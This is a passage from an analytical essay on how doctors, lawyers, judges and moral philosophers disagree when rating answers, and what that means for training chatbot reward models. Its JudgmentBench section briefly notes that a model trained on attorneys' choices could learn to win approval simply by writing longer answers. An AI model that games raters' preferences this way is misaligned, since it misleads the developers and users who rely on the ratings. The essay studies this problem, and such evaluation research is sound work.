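All three are recognisable ways to practise psychiatry. The researchers argue that averaging them produces a standard that none of the psychiatrists holds. An answer with a referral but no disclaimer might get a 4 from A, a 4 from B and a 2 from C, which averages 3.3. In the rubric, a 3 is for an answer with a partial disclaimer that is slightly too directive, which is not how any of the three saw this answer.

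However, a reward model mainly learns which answers score higher than others, and averaging can rank answers correctly even when the average score describes nobody's view. If adding a short reminder raises C's rating from 2 to 4 and leaves the other two ratings unchanged, the version with the reminder, which all three accept, gets the higher average. Averaging causes trouble when psychiatrists disagree about whether a change improves an answer. Suppose B gives a warm, informal answer a 5 and C gives it a 1, while a formal answer that opens with a disclaimer gets the reverse. Each averages 3. A mixture of the two that gets a 3 from B and a 4 from C beats both with 3.5. The mixture may be a fair compromise, but it is neither psychiatrist's first choice, and a developer who sees only the averages won't know that it has chosen a compromise.

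Adding more raters wouldn't necessarily resolve the disagreement. According to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026), the researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a professional meeting, who split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. The poll makes it less likely that the original three raters were unusual, but it doesn't show that the larger group split for the same reasons.

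The evidence for the three outlooks is also thin. Only one psychiatrist represented each outlook, so the study can't separate an outlook from one person's habits. The interviews came after the ratings, and the psychiatrists may have described a more consistent philosophy than the one they had used. Nobody rated the same answer twice, so some of the disagreement could come from careless errors. All three trained in the United States, and they judged single written replies, without the history and body language that psychiatrists normally rely on.

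The paper also contradicts itself about harm. Its main text treats C's high scores for severity and likelihood of harm as a sign that C found the answers the most dangerous. But the rubric in the appendix defines 5 as no foreseeable harm and 1 as likely death or irreversible harm. If C used the printed scale, C saw the least harm of the three. C is unlikely to have used the scale in reverse, because an average of 4.73 would then mean that C expected a typical answer to be close to lethal.

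C therefore seems to have found the answers nearly harmless, but cold and not open enough about coming from an AI. Over all eight factors, B gave the higher rating in 37% of comparisons with C, and C did so in 31%, so C wasn't simply the strictest rater. Anyone who trains a model on these ratings needs to know which way the harm scales run, because reading them backwards would reward the answers that the psychiatrists thought most harmful.

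### 186 physicians and one criterion at a time

The other study, Borgohain and Mariathas's analysis of HealthBench, covers 60,896 judgments in which a physician marked one of 34 criteria as met or not met. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

Borgohain and Mariathas estimated how much different sources contributed to the variation in grades. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4%, because few physicians were much more lenient than the rest. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%. Medical specialty made little difference, and excluding the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

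Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the leftover 81.8% to inconsistent judgment, but it also includes real differences in quality between answers, such as when two physicians agree that one answer meets a criterion and another doesn't. Their statistical model can't separate these differences from inconsistency because it has no separate term for the answer being graded.

The HealthBench physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two physicians grading at random at that rate would agree in about 65% of cases. They agreed in 77.5%, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.36. The psychiatrists' ICC was 0.27 when the researchers pooled all eight factors. The physicians agreed somewhat better than the psychiatrists, but by much less than the 2.4% figure might suggest.

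#### Evaluative wording

If doctors disagree because of their values, we might expect them to disagree more about criteria with evaluative wording. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models sort the criteria, and the models labelled 70.3% of them normative by majority vote. The models agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.43), and the share each labelled normative ranged from 71% for Gemini to 91% for Claude.

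Doctors disagreed more when the wording was more normative, but wording and length together explained only about 1% of the disagreement. This is some evidence against a simple link between evaluative language and disagreement, but weak evidence about values, because wording is a poor guide to where doctors' values differ. Doctors may all agree on what counts as "respectful" but apply different thresholds to a factual-sounding criterion such as "recommends emergency care if needed".

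#### Missing information and medical uncertainty

The clearest result concerned missing information. Physicians had separately labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved:

| Kind of uncertainty | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguity raised the odds of disagreement 2.55 times. Genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference.

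Psychiatrist B's experience suggests that missing context can cause disagreement. B had to imagine who was receiving each answer, and pointed out that another rater might imagine someone else. A doctor who pictures a baby with a fever and one who pictures a healthy ten-year-old can give different verdicts even if they share the same values. More detail in the question would resolve that kind of disagreement.

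The result for medical uncertainty is harder to explain if doctors disagree mainly because they have different thresholds for acting. Different thresholds should matter whenever the outcome is uncertain, whether because of a vague message or the limits of medicine. The criteria may have already settled the matter. If a criterion requires an answer to admit that the evidence is unclear, doctors with different thresholds can agree that the answer does so. Disagreement was lowest, at 19.2%, for the group of criteria about hedging. Still, the result counts against treating every medical disagreement as a dispute about risk. Even missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of the variation remains unexplained.

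### Why the studies seem to conflict

The 2.4% figure measures only how much higher some physicians' grades were than others' across the board. Doctors with very different values can still give similar grades on average.

Suppose two doctors grade 20 answers. One fails five for sending people to hospital too readily, and the other fails five different answers for leaving too many people at home. Each passes 15 of the 20, so knowing which doctor gave a grade doesn't help predict whether it was a pass or a fail. But they disagree about half of the answers, for opposite reasons.

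The psychiatrists' ratings show something similar. B and C had similar overall averages, 3.76 and 3.64, but they were 1.4 points apart on boundaries. C's generous harm ratings hid much of that difference. HealthBench contains a hint of the same pattern. When Borgohain and Mariathas let each physician have a different standard for each criterion, the share of variation they had assigned to the criterion split in half. This suggests that physicians differed about how strictly to apply particular criteria, even though few were strict about everything.

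The form of the question also affects how much doctors disagree. On a five-point scale, the rater has to weigh an answer's strengths and faults. A narrow yes-or-no question leaves less to weigh, but raters can still differ in strictness. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians independently judged whether each of 50 answers handled uncertainty appropriately. One passed 52% and the other passed 70%, with a kappa of 0.47.

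HealthBench usually couldn't show whether physicians fell into camps, because 94.1% of its cases had only two graders. If a share p of all physicians would mark a criterion as met, two randomly chosen physicians agree with probability:

p² + (1 − p)²

When the profession is evenly divided, the two graders agree half the time. When it is divided 70 to 30, they agree 58% of the time. A large minority of doctors could therefore disagree on many cases that look settled. When the two graders disagree, their grades don't show which view is more common. The psychiatrist study has the opposite weakness, because every rater judged every answer but there were only three raters.

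Like the psychiatrists, the HealthBench physicians never graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked again at borderline breast biopsies gave the same diagnosis as before only 53% of the time. If the physicians were that inconsistent, slips would explain much of the 22.5%.

Each HealthBench criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, but the physicians in this part of the project judged only whether an answer met the criterion. Values may matter most in setting the points, and the physicians' grades don't show whether they would have awarded the same ones. The grades also leave out most of the criteria, because they cover only the 34 that many conversations share. In a sample of 41,180 HealthBench criteria used in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), 35,028 each applied to only one conversation.

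The two studies are therefore compatible. HealthBench provides good evidence that few doctors are harsh or lenient about everything, and that some disagreement would disappear if raters had more information. The study of psychiatrists shows that doctors can also disagree consistently about what a chatbot should do for its users. Neither study shows how common this consistent disagreement is.

### Rubrics that produce agreement

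Other researchers have reached much higher agreement by giving raters detailed rubrics. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested VERA-MH, a safety test for chatbots that talk to people at risk of suicide. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, three clinicians to each, on, for example, whether the chatbot noticed the risk and guided the user to human help. Their answers to a 30-item form determined the ratings. Alpha was 0.77, although suicide was one of the subjects the psychiatrists had disagreed about most.

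In *VERA-MH*, which describes the test, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the improvement to breaking the rubric into narrow, mostly yes-or-no questions. This helps because it removes the kind of confusion that arose over the psychiatrists' boundaries scale. But other things may also have helped. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that developed the test. They trained with the rubric first, and the researchers gave them feedback after every 30 conversations.

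The three clinicians still split on 25% of the ratings. The most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. The rubric makes such extremes likely because a single serious fault determines the rating, so two clinicians who disagree about one item can give opposite ratings.

The VERA-MH clinicians had little to decide on the question that divided A and C, because their rubric classifies a failure to disclose that the chatbot is an AI as "suboptimal but low potential for harm". That is stricter than A, who didn't require a disclaimer, and apparently milder than C, who considered answers without one inadequate. A clinician could disagree with the classification and still apply it correctly, so high agreement would show that the clinicians had followed the rubric, not that they shared its view of disclaimers.

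Belli and colleagues, who developed the VERA-MH test, acknowledge that choosing what to measure is a question of power. They invited comments on the test for 60 days, including from people with lived experience and advocacy groups. Inviting comments is a better way to settle a value question than leaving it to whoever writes the rubric, though the developers still decided which comments to adopt.

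#### Raters without clinical training

Experts can make much of the judgment in advance by helping to write the rubric, which leaves less to the rater. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) wrote seven yes-or-no criteria with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. Two people with no clinical training then applied the criteria to 64 chatbot answers to users with delusions or hallucinations, and agreed with a kappa of 0.80.

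Some of the criteria are debatable. An answer is at fault if it challenges the user's delusion, gives any practical advice other than a referral, or encourages the user to keep talking. The researchers penalise challenging the delusion because it may lead the user to look for more evidence for it. Yet they also cite guidelines that tell clinicians to encourage patients to re-evaluate their beliefs. A chatbot might well be worse at this than a therapist, so the rule is defensible. Psychiatrist B, who worried about users who close the chat and don't come back, might object to penalising an answer that encourages someone to keep talking. The two raters' agreement has no bearing on that objection, because they had to decide only whether an answer gave such encouragement.

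Language models can apply such rubrics too. On VERA-MH, GPT-4o agreed with the clinicians' majority verdict at an alpha of 0.81. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with physicians' scores 82% of the time on one set of clinical cases, while physicians agreed with each other 77% of the time. If language models and people without medical training can apply a rubric about as consistently as doctors, then most of the expert judgment and most of the value judgment went into writing the rubric.

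#### Agreement by removal or instruction

Some researchers drop whole criteria that raters dispute. *TherapyGym* (2026) scored therapy chatbots on a standard scale for cognitive behavioural therapy, but left out qualities on which raters' agreement was 0.35 or lower. One of these was guided discovery, in which a therapist asks questions that help patients examine their own beliefs. Dropping it was reasonable, since training on an unreliable score makes little sense. But a chatbot trained on the remaining scores is not rewarded for a skill that many therapists consider central.

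A rubric can even produce agreement about how much something matters. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), language models graded how serious it was to leave particular facts out of a clinical note. Without a rubric, two models from the same family had a kappa of only 0.18. One rated 52 omissions as less than critical, and the other called 37 of those critical. With a rubric, two models from different families reached 0.66. In a larger set of omissions, one family of models rated 51% critical without the rubric and 64% with it. These graders weren't doctors, but the result shows a rubric can make raters stricter as well as more consistent.

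#### Would other doctors write the same rubric?

A rubric resolves a disagreement if the raters had misunderstood the question or pictured different patients. If they understood the question but cared about different things, the people who wrote the rubric have decided the matter for them. One way to tell which has happened is to check whether doctors who didn't write the rubric would choose the same criteria and give them the same weight.

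*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes close to such a test. Chinese physicians wrote 2,500 medical cases with 30 yes-or-no criteria each. Two separate groups of physicians then graded the same answers, making 82,500 decisions per group. Their agreement ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 on macro-F1, depending on which model had written the answers. Macro-F1 averages how well one group's labels match the other's for "met" and for "not met". A perfect score is 1, and random labels would have scored about 0.5.

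The researchers also asked physicians to answer 285 of the cases themselves. Other physicians graded these answers and found that they met only 34% of the criteria, or about ten out of 30. This is surely partly because doctors write briefly and leave out things they consider obvious. But judging by their own answers, the physicians agreed much less about what to include than about whether an answer contained a given item.

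Some of the choices behind the criteria aren't purely medical. Under the general list that the authors consulted, chatbots should put Chinese guidelines ahead of foreign ones, direct patients to the appropriate level of China's hospital system, and respect religious objections to treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses' refusal of blood transfusions. These may be sensible rules for a chatbot in China, but a doctor elsewhere could recognise that an answer follows them and still not want it to.

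*ClinConsensus* also gives every criterion equal weight, so an answer loses as much for omitting an urgent warning as for omitting a minor courtesy. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores how serious different errors are, and leave weighting by severity for later work. But equal weighting is also a judgment about how much each error matters, and the physicians' agreement about what each answer contains can't justify it.

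## Disagreement among lawyers and judges

Lawyers, like doctors, disagree about which answers are better. But legal systems have had to set explicit rules about who makes the final decision, and that person often isn't the one who knows the most.

### Who gets to decide

A judge's practical authority comes from holding an office and following a procedure, so a ruling binds both sides even if a law professor understands the statute better. For example, American immigration judges decide whether people fleeing persecution may stay in the country. They must be lawyers, so the job requires some expertise, but they hold it because the attorney general appointed them. The Washington Examiner's *How Trump reshaped immigration court to crush asylum* reports that more than 200 of them were fired or resigned in 2025 and early 2026. Those former judges can no longer grant asylum, though they know as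 much asylum law as they did in office.

A lawyer with a client has expertise but does not hold a judge's office. The American Bar Association's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021) sets out Model Rule 1.2, a template that each state can adapt. Under this rule, a lawyer must follow the client's decisions about the objectives of a case and consult the client about the means. The client decides whether to settle. In a criminal case, the client also decides how to plead, whether to give up a jury trial and whether to testify. Many states use the rule unchanged. Alaska also lets the client decide whether to appeal, and Kansas explicitly lets the lawyer choose the means.

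Objectives and means can be hard to separate. A lawyer who picks one of two ways to win a case may also be choosing how much the client will pay, or whether the client's sister has to testify. According to the comments in the Minnesota Legislature's *Scope of Representation and Allocation of Authority Between Client and Lawyer*, clients normally defer to their lawyers on technical, legal and tactical questions, but lawyers usually defer to their clients on expense and on concern for other people whom the case might harm. The rule doesn't establish who prevails if they can't agree, but the lawyer may be able to withdraw, and the client can fire the lawyer.

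A client may still have the right to decide even when his lawyer thinks the decision puts his life at risk. In *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018), McCoy's lawyer told the jury that McCoy had killed three people, hoping to save him from the death penalty. McCoy had insisted that he was innocent and had tried to fire the lawyer. The Supreme Court held that overriding a client's refusal to admit guilt automatically requires a new trial, whether or not the strategy was wise. Teaching slides from the University of Houston Law Center contrast this with *Florida v. Nixon* (2004), in which the lawyer also conceded guilt, but Nixon had not responded when asked about the idea. The Court did not require a new trial. A lawyer may therefore have to rely on professional judgment when a client is silent, but can't use it to overrule a client who has refused to admit guilt.

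### What attorneys agree on

JudgmentBench, the legal test described earlier, measures how well practising attorneys can recognise good work when someone else has set the objective. Yang and colleagues recruited 51 attorneys with a median of ten years' experience. The 30 tasks included answering the arguments in a brief and rewriting a clause to favour the client. Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to write answers that were "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and completeness.

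The attorneys produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise judgments. Each attorney used only one method on any given task.

| | Pairwise choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual comparisons that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |

The two figures for pairwise choices seem incompatible at first, because a single attorney picks the intended answer only two times in three, yet the order comes out almost perfect.

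The correlation describes the verdict of a group. For each task, the researchers combined all the attorneys' choices into one ranking of the three quality levels. A correlation of 1 means that the ranking matched the intended order, and swapping two neighbouring levels lowers it to 0.5. On average, 17 attorneys judged each pair of levels on each task. If each of them independently has a 66.9% chance of choosing the intended answer, the chance that at least nine of the 17 do so is:

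P(majority is right) = Σ C(17, k) × 0.669ᵏ × 0.331¹⁷⁻ᵏ, for k from 9 to 17, ≈ 0.93

Here C(17, k) is the number of ways to choose k attorneys out of 17. The actual result was close to this, with the pooled choices putting two levels in the intended order in 91% of cases. Pooling many weak judgments can produce a strong one if their errors aren't biased in the same direction.

Pooling helped the rubric scores much less. The same rough calculation with 54.2% gives a majority that is right about 64% of the time, and the average rubric scores put two levels in the intended order in only 57% of cases. Yang and colleagues found that higher-quality and lower-quality answers earned the same points on a given criterion about three-quarters of the time. If a rubric gives no points for the difference between two answers, adding graders makes the scores more precise but doesn't separate the answers.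 The contrast between 0.908 and 0.150 is therefore real, but pooling makes it look larger than the difference between one attorney's choice and one attorney's rubric scores.

#### Agreement between attorneys

Two attorneys who compared the same two quality levels on the same task agreed only 55.3% of the time. This is almost exactly the 55.7% expected if each independently matched the intended order 66.9% of the time (0.669² + 0.331² ≈ 0.557). Individual attorneys agreed with the majority of the others 66.2% of the time.

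These figures don't show how often attorneys disagree about identical answers, because the researchers generated 50 versions of each answer and two attorneys rarely saw the same pair. Rubric scores overlapped more often, and their reliability across those 206 overlaps was moderate, at 0.442. A developer could learn a useful pattern from hundreds of attorneys' choices, but one attorney's vote is weak evidence about which answer is better.

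The pattern may also include a preference for longer answers. The answer intended to be better was longer in 99.3% of comparisons. In a follow-up, the researchers had the model rewrite the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones. Twelve attorneys then judged 300 of the pairs again, and the share of choices favouring the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

If being longer helps the excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounts for half the fall, or 13.3 percentage points. That is about 66% of the excellent answers' original lead of 20.3 points over chance. Some of this preference for length may be sound judgment, because a longer legal analysis can cover more of the issues. The estimate is also imprecise, but a model trained on these choices could easily learn to write long answers.

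More experienced attorneys didn't match the intended order more often. Those with four to seven years in practice matched it 74.3% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those with 20 years or more. Senior attorneys may have judged less carefully, or they may have wanted something other than the instructions' definition of excellent, such as a shorter memo. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the intended order 89.0% of the time, which makes it a better judge than the attorneys only if that order was right.

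#### What the test leaves out

The results support the idea that attorneys share some sense of legal craft. The excellent answer's length put it at a disadvantage, but it still won more often than the researchers' simple model would predict from length alone.

But the attorneys hardly had to make trade-offs, because all six qualities rose and fell together in the answers they compared. An excellent answer was supposed to beat an intermediate one whatever weight a lawyer gave to depth or precision. The researchers also tested answers that were strong on some qualities and weak on others, but only a language model judged those.

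The tasks also left out conflicts between people's interests. An attorney who rewrites a clause to favour the client doesn't have to consider whether it is fair to the other side, or whether the client would gain more from a friendly relationship than from a tough contract. The test contains no family, criminal or immigration cases, and Yang and colleagues note that legal aid and public defence need evaluations designed for their clients' needs.

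### Whether training protects against bias

A lawyer's political values could affect her ratings even when she tries only to apply the law. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) tested whether legal training prevents this. They gave two invented cases to 253 American state judges, 800 members of the public, more than 200 lawyers and at least 250 law students.

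In one case, a group had left 400 large water containers in a desert wildlife preserve near the Mexican border. Participants had to decide whether this broke a law against depositing "junk" or "debris". Half read that the containers were for migrants crossing the border, and half read that they were for workers building a border fence. The legal question was the same in both versions.

The other case concerned a police officer who leaked confidential information to a family planning centre, which either supported or opposed abortion. Participants had to decide whether the officer could be guilty without knowing that the leak was illegal. The centre's views were irrelevant to that question.

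The researchers asked everyone four questions about their values, on subjects such as equality and government interference. Members of the public who favoured hierarchy and individual responsibility found a violation 77% of the time when the water was for migrants, but 41% of the time when it was for the fence builders. Those with egalitarian and communitarian values leaned the other way, at 52% and 74%. The table shows how much the irrelevant detail moved people towards the verdict that suited their values, averaged over both cases:

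| Group | Shift in percentage points | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 22 | ±6 |
| Law students | 12 | ±14 |
| Lawyers | 2 | ±14 |
| Judges | −5 | ±12 |

The judges' figure is negative because they moved slightly in the opposite direction, but it isn't clearly different from zero. Judges and lawyers were clearly less affected than the public. The result for students is too uncertain to show whether they were closer to the judges and lawyers or to the public.

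Judges and lawyers still divided over the risks of climate change and legal marijuana along much the same political lines as everyone else. Kahan and colleagues conclude that legal training protects people from political bias only when they are reasoning about law. They attribute the protection to what the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called "situation sense", a trained ability to notice the features of a case that matter legally.

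This is good evidence that expertise can include more than factual knowledge, since a lawyer can also learn which considerations to ignore. However, the experiment used only two hypothetical cases, and it can't rule out a small bias among judges because the results fit a shift of zero only 2.7 times better than a shift of five points.

In both cases, the political detail was also legally irrelevant. Kahan and colleagues call values "extrinsic" if a judge should not use them, such as sympathy for fence builders, and "intrinsic" if the law requires the judge to apply them.

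In a 1999 experiment, Richard Redding and Dickon Reppucci showed judges research on whether the death penalty deters crime. The judges' politics didn't predict whether they would admit the research as evidence, but did predict whether they would treat it as decisive in ruling on whether the death penalty is constitutional. Kahan and colleagues don't count this as bias, because the constitutional question partly requires a moral judgment.

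They may be right, but if so, legal training doesn't make judges agree on the moral judgments the law requires. And if the distinction treats every question that splits judges along political lines as one that calls for values, no such split could be evidence of bias.

### When judges diverge

Asylum decisions show how much judges can differ outside an experiment. TRAC, a data research centre at Syracuse University, compares judges who sit in the same immigration court. In 2007, it found that one New York judge denied asylum in 91.6% of cases and another in 9.5%. More recently, it found gaps between the strictest and most lenient judges of 83 percentage points in Newark and 80 in Boston.

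These comparisons are between extremes, and larger courts are more likely to have a judge at either end. They also don't show how two judges would decide the same case, because some judges may hear stronger claims than others. Still, differences in legal knowledge are unlikely to explain gaps this large between lawyers who apply the same federal law. TRAC points to judges' backgrounds, experiences and judicial philosophies.

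The asylum figures are consistent with the experiment on bias. The water container case depended on the meaning of a few words, whereas an asylum judge must decide whether to believe an applicant's story and whether the danger is great enough. Two judges could agree about the danger and still demand different amounts of proof, just as two doctors can agree about a child's fever and disagree about when to send the child to hospital.

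The way judges decide as a group can also change quickly. According to the Washington Examiner's *Asylum denial rates reach all-time high under Trump* (2026), immigration judges denied 94% of the asylum claims they decided in June 2026, compared with 50% in June 2024. Judges who deny almost every claim will usually agree with one another, but they may be no better at telling strong claims from weak ones. The same applies to raters who approve almost every answer.

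The choice of judges may explain part of the change. The Trump administration removed judges who often granted asylum and sought to replace them. But TRAC found that the share of applicants who won asylum was already falling steadily under President Biden, with no visible break when the administration changed. It fell from 38.2% in August 2024 to 19.2% a year later.

An immigration judge's ruling has legal force even if another judge would have decided the case differently, because the authority comes from the judge's office. A lawyer who rates chatbot answers holds no such office, so any right she has to settle a question of value must come from another source. The users her ratings affect also get no hearing and no appeal.

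### Rating advice on whether to settle or sue

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to accept $30,000 from his former employer or sue for unfair dismissal. One answer urges him to settle and another to sue. A lawyer who rates the answers thinks that the man has a 50% chance of winning $100,000 and that a trial would cost him $15,000 whether he wins or loses.

Let p be his chance of winning, W the award, c the cost of the trial and S the settlement. Let v be what going to trial is worth to him apart from the money. It is positive if he wants his employer to answer for its conduct in public, and negative if he dreads being cross-examined. If he cares only about the average result, suing is better when:

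pW − c + v > S

By the lawyer's figures, suing would bring in an average of $35,000, before counting v. The client should therefore sue unless he would give up more than $5,000 to avoid a trial. If he would lose his home after losing $15,000, he has another strong reason to settle, because the average doesn't show that risk.

The lawyer can estimate p, W and c much better than the man can. She may also know from experience that clients underestimate how unpleasant a trial will be, and she should tell him so. But she can't work out v from the law. Model Rule 1.2 leaves this decision to the client. The rule doesn't govern a rater who has no client, but a stranger rating answers for a developer knows even less about what this man wants than his own lawyer would.

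The evidence supports trusting the rater on some parts of the comparison. JudgmentBench suggests that a group of lawyers could usually identify the more careful analysis of the user's claim, although they might favour the longer one. The experiment with judges suggests that a lawyer who dislikes big companies could still read an employment statute fairly. Neither result gives a developer reason to think that the rater knows from her training how much a day in court is worth to the user. The asylum figures suggest that equally qualified lawyers might answer that question very differently, so the chatbot's advice could depend on which lawyer the developer hired.

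If the man hasn't said what he wants, the chatbot has to choose an approach without knowing, as Nixon's lawyer did. A lawyer could reasonably prefer a third answer that explains the odds and costs, warns him about any deadline for suing, and asks what he hopes to get from the case. But if he has already said that he can't face a trial, the chatbot serves him badly by pressing him to sue for an extra $5,000 on average, even if its statements of law are all correct.

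## Whether anyone is an expert in ethics

A doctor doesn't learn from her training how much a patient's wishes should count against his safety, nor does a lawyer learn what a day in court is worth to a client. A developer might therefore look for raters whose expertise is in values themselves, such as moral philosophers, who spend their careers on such questions. Hospitals already seek help with such questions. *The Issue of Expertise in Clinical Ethics* (Agich, 2009) reports that 1% of US hospitals had an ethics committee in 1983 and more than 93% had one by 1999. These committees help staff, patients and families with disputes over care, such as whether to stop treatment.

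It is less clear what the advisers are experts in. Most members of hospital committees are health professionals with no formal education in ethics. *Philosophers in research ethics committees* reports interviews with people whose background in ethics had led them to join committees that review proposed studies. They denied being ethics experts, since they took an expert to be someone who knows right from wrong better than others, but they still thought they had useful skills.

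### Four kinds of moral expertise

Calling someone a moral expert can mean at least four things:

- **Reliable moral judgment:** she reaches correct verdicts about what to do more often than most people.
- **Skill in moral argument:** she can work out what a moral claim implies and find the flaw in a bad argument.
- **Knowledge of moral theories:** she knows the main accounts of what makes acts right, and the objections to each.
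- **Good conduct:** she acts well.

A person can have one of these without the others. Agich compares people who can read a map of some countryside with people who have hiked it. The map readers know about places far from any trail, and the hikers know details that maps leave out. Similarly, a professor may know every moral theory but not know what to do at a patient's bedside, while an experienced nurse who has read none of them copes well there. Agich thinks an ethics consultant needs both kinds of knowledge.

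Good conduct probably matters least to a developer. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011) compares 198 ethics professors with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments on eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, answering students' emails and staying in touch with their mothers. The ethicists held somewhat stricter views on some of these, but they didn't clearly behave better on any. They could still have had good judgment, just as a doctor who smokes can know that smoking is harmful.

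Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, draws a more useful distinction between strong and weak moral experts. A strong moral expert knows the correct moral position and can reliably draw sound conclusions from it, meaning conclusions that follow from true premises. A weak moral expert knows several positions that might be correct and can reliably work out what each implies.

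For example, a weak expert can show that if a competent adult's refusal always outweighs their safety, a chatbot shouldn't press the man with heart failure to go to hospital. A strong expert would also know whether his refusal does outweigh his safety, which medical training doesn't teach.

### The case for moral experts

The philosopher C. D. Broad wrote that moral philosophers have "no special information not available to the general public" about right and wrong (quoted in Singer 2024). Peter Singer argued against this view in his 1972 article "Moral Experts".

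In *Writings on an Ethical Life*, Singer argues that reaching a moral conclusion carefully requires gathering information, deciding which of it is relevant, combining it with a basic moral position, and guarding against bias. Someone deciding whether to eat meat, for example, has to keep her appetite from influencing her judgment. Singer concludes that people who know moral concepts and arguments well, and have ample time to think, should reach sound conclusions more often than other people.

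Mintz-Woo objects that having time isn't a mark of expertise. If two people draw the same conclusions from the same starting points, the slower one isn't more of an expert. The correction is small, because Singer can still say that time helps people develop the skill.

The moral position a philosopher starts from is a bigger problem. Careful reasoning will lead two philosophers to the same conclusion only if they start from similar positions. If one believes that a longer life is almost always better and the other that people should choose how they die, reasoning more carefully may only make each more certain of a different answer about the man with heart failure. Singer makes a good case that training improves reasoning, but gives less reason to think that it improves the starting position.

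In *Are Moral Philosophers Moral Experts?*, Gesang (2010) defends a more limited claim about philosophers' expertise. He defines moral experts as people whose moral judgments are very likely to be correct, and for the right reasons. He accepts a version of the coherence theory, which holds that a moral judgment is justified if it fits well with a person's other judgments and principles. Philosophers have practice in finding and resolving conflicts among judgments and principles. But people's moral experiences differ, partly because their theories and values shape them, so equally careful people can reach different coherent views.

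Gesang calls philosophers "semi-experts". A physicist can end a discussion by telling a student that he is wrong, but an ethicist can't do that with the other members of her committee. On this view, an ethicist's vote for one chatbot answer gives other raters a reason to reconsider their votes, but doesn't oblige them to change them.

### Whether everyone already knows enough

In *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, Archard (2011) rejects four common objections to moral expertise: that philosophers disagree too much, that nobody can identify the experts, that morality isn't objective, and that ordinary people don't follow experts' advice. He thinks a better objection comes from how philosophers build their theories.

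Moral philosophers test a theory against common-sense morality, the basic precepts that ordinary people understand and live by. If a theory implied that torturing people for fun was acceptable, philosophers would reject it, and they wouldn't need any special knowledge to do so. Archard argues that because moral theories rest on what everyone already knows, philosophers can't claim special access to moral truths.

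*Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts!* (Gordon, 2014) rejects this argument. One strong reply is that people can share a starting point without being equally good at reasoning from it. Almost everyone can count, but few can prove theorems about numbers. Similarly, someone who accepts that promises matter and that suffering is bad may not notice that two of her own opinions conflict.

The comparison with mathematics works best where shared precepts lead to a single conclusion. Common-sense morality includes precepts to save lives and to respect people's decisions, but it doesn't determine how many points a rubric should give to each. A philosopher who has developed both precepts further than anyone else may still have to choose between them.

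Archard adds that even if philosophers had limited expertise, they shouldn't want other people to defer to it, because people have an interest in running their own lives and in governing themselves together. Even a true moral expert would still have to answer Estlund's question about what gives her authority over other people.

### Disagreement, and the comparison with medicine

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey asked 1,785 philosophers a wide range of questions. On moral theory, they divided roughly evenly between consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. Consequentialism judges acts by their results. Deontology holds that some duties and rights bind us even when breaking them would have better results, and virtue ethics puts good character first. The table, taken from PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, gives the share who accepted or leaned towards each answer. Respondents could choose more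 than one.

| Question | Philosophers' answers |
|---|---|
| Which moral theory? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
| Turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one? | Yes 63%, no 13% |
| Push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley from killing five? | Yes 22%, no 56% |
| Is it acceptable to eat meat? | Yes 48%, no 45% |
| Is first-trimester abortion permissible? | Yes 82%, no 13% |
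| Is capital punishment permissible? | Yes 18%, no 75% |

(The "no" figure for meat adds vegetarians and vegans, so it counts anyone who chose both answers twice.)

Only 20% to 25% chose each of the three theories alone. If we pick two of these philosophers at random, the chance that both chose the same single theory is about 15% (0.20² + 0.21² + 0.25²), while the chance that they gave the same answer about abortion is about 68%. Philosophers can therefore agree about many cases even when they hold different theories.

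Philosophers' agreement about cases is somewhat reassuring for a developer who wants verdicts and doesn't mind which theory they come from. But philosophers may agree about abortion because they have similar politics and backgrounds, just as two raters from the same counselling programme may agree about emotional support. Most of these philosophers also aren't specialists in ethics.

Medical ethicists disagree too, which limited an early attempt to automate their advice. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, a program that learned from one professional ethicist. For cases such as a patient refusing treatment, she rated each possible response on four duties: respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just. She also marked the response she thought right overall, and the program searched for a rule that would explain all her choices. It couldn't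 learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it could approximate what its trainer would say. A modern reward model can learn from both, but only by blending their verdicts.

#### Medicine as a gold standard

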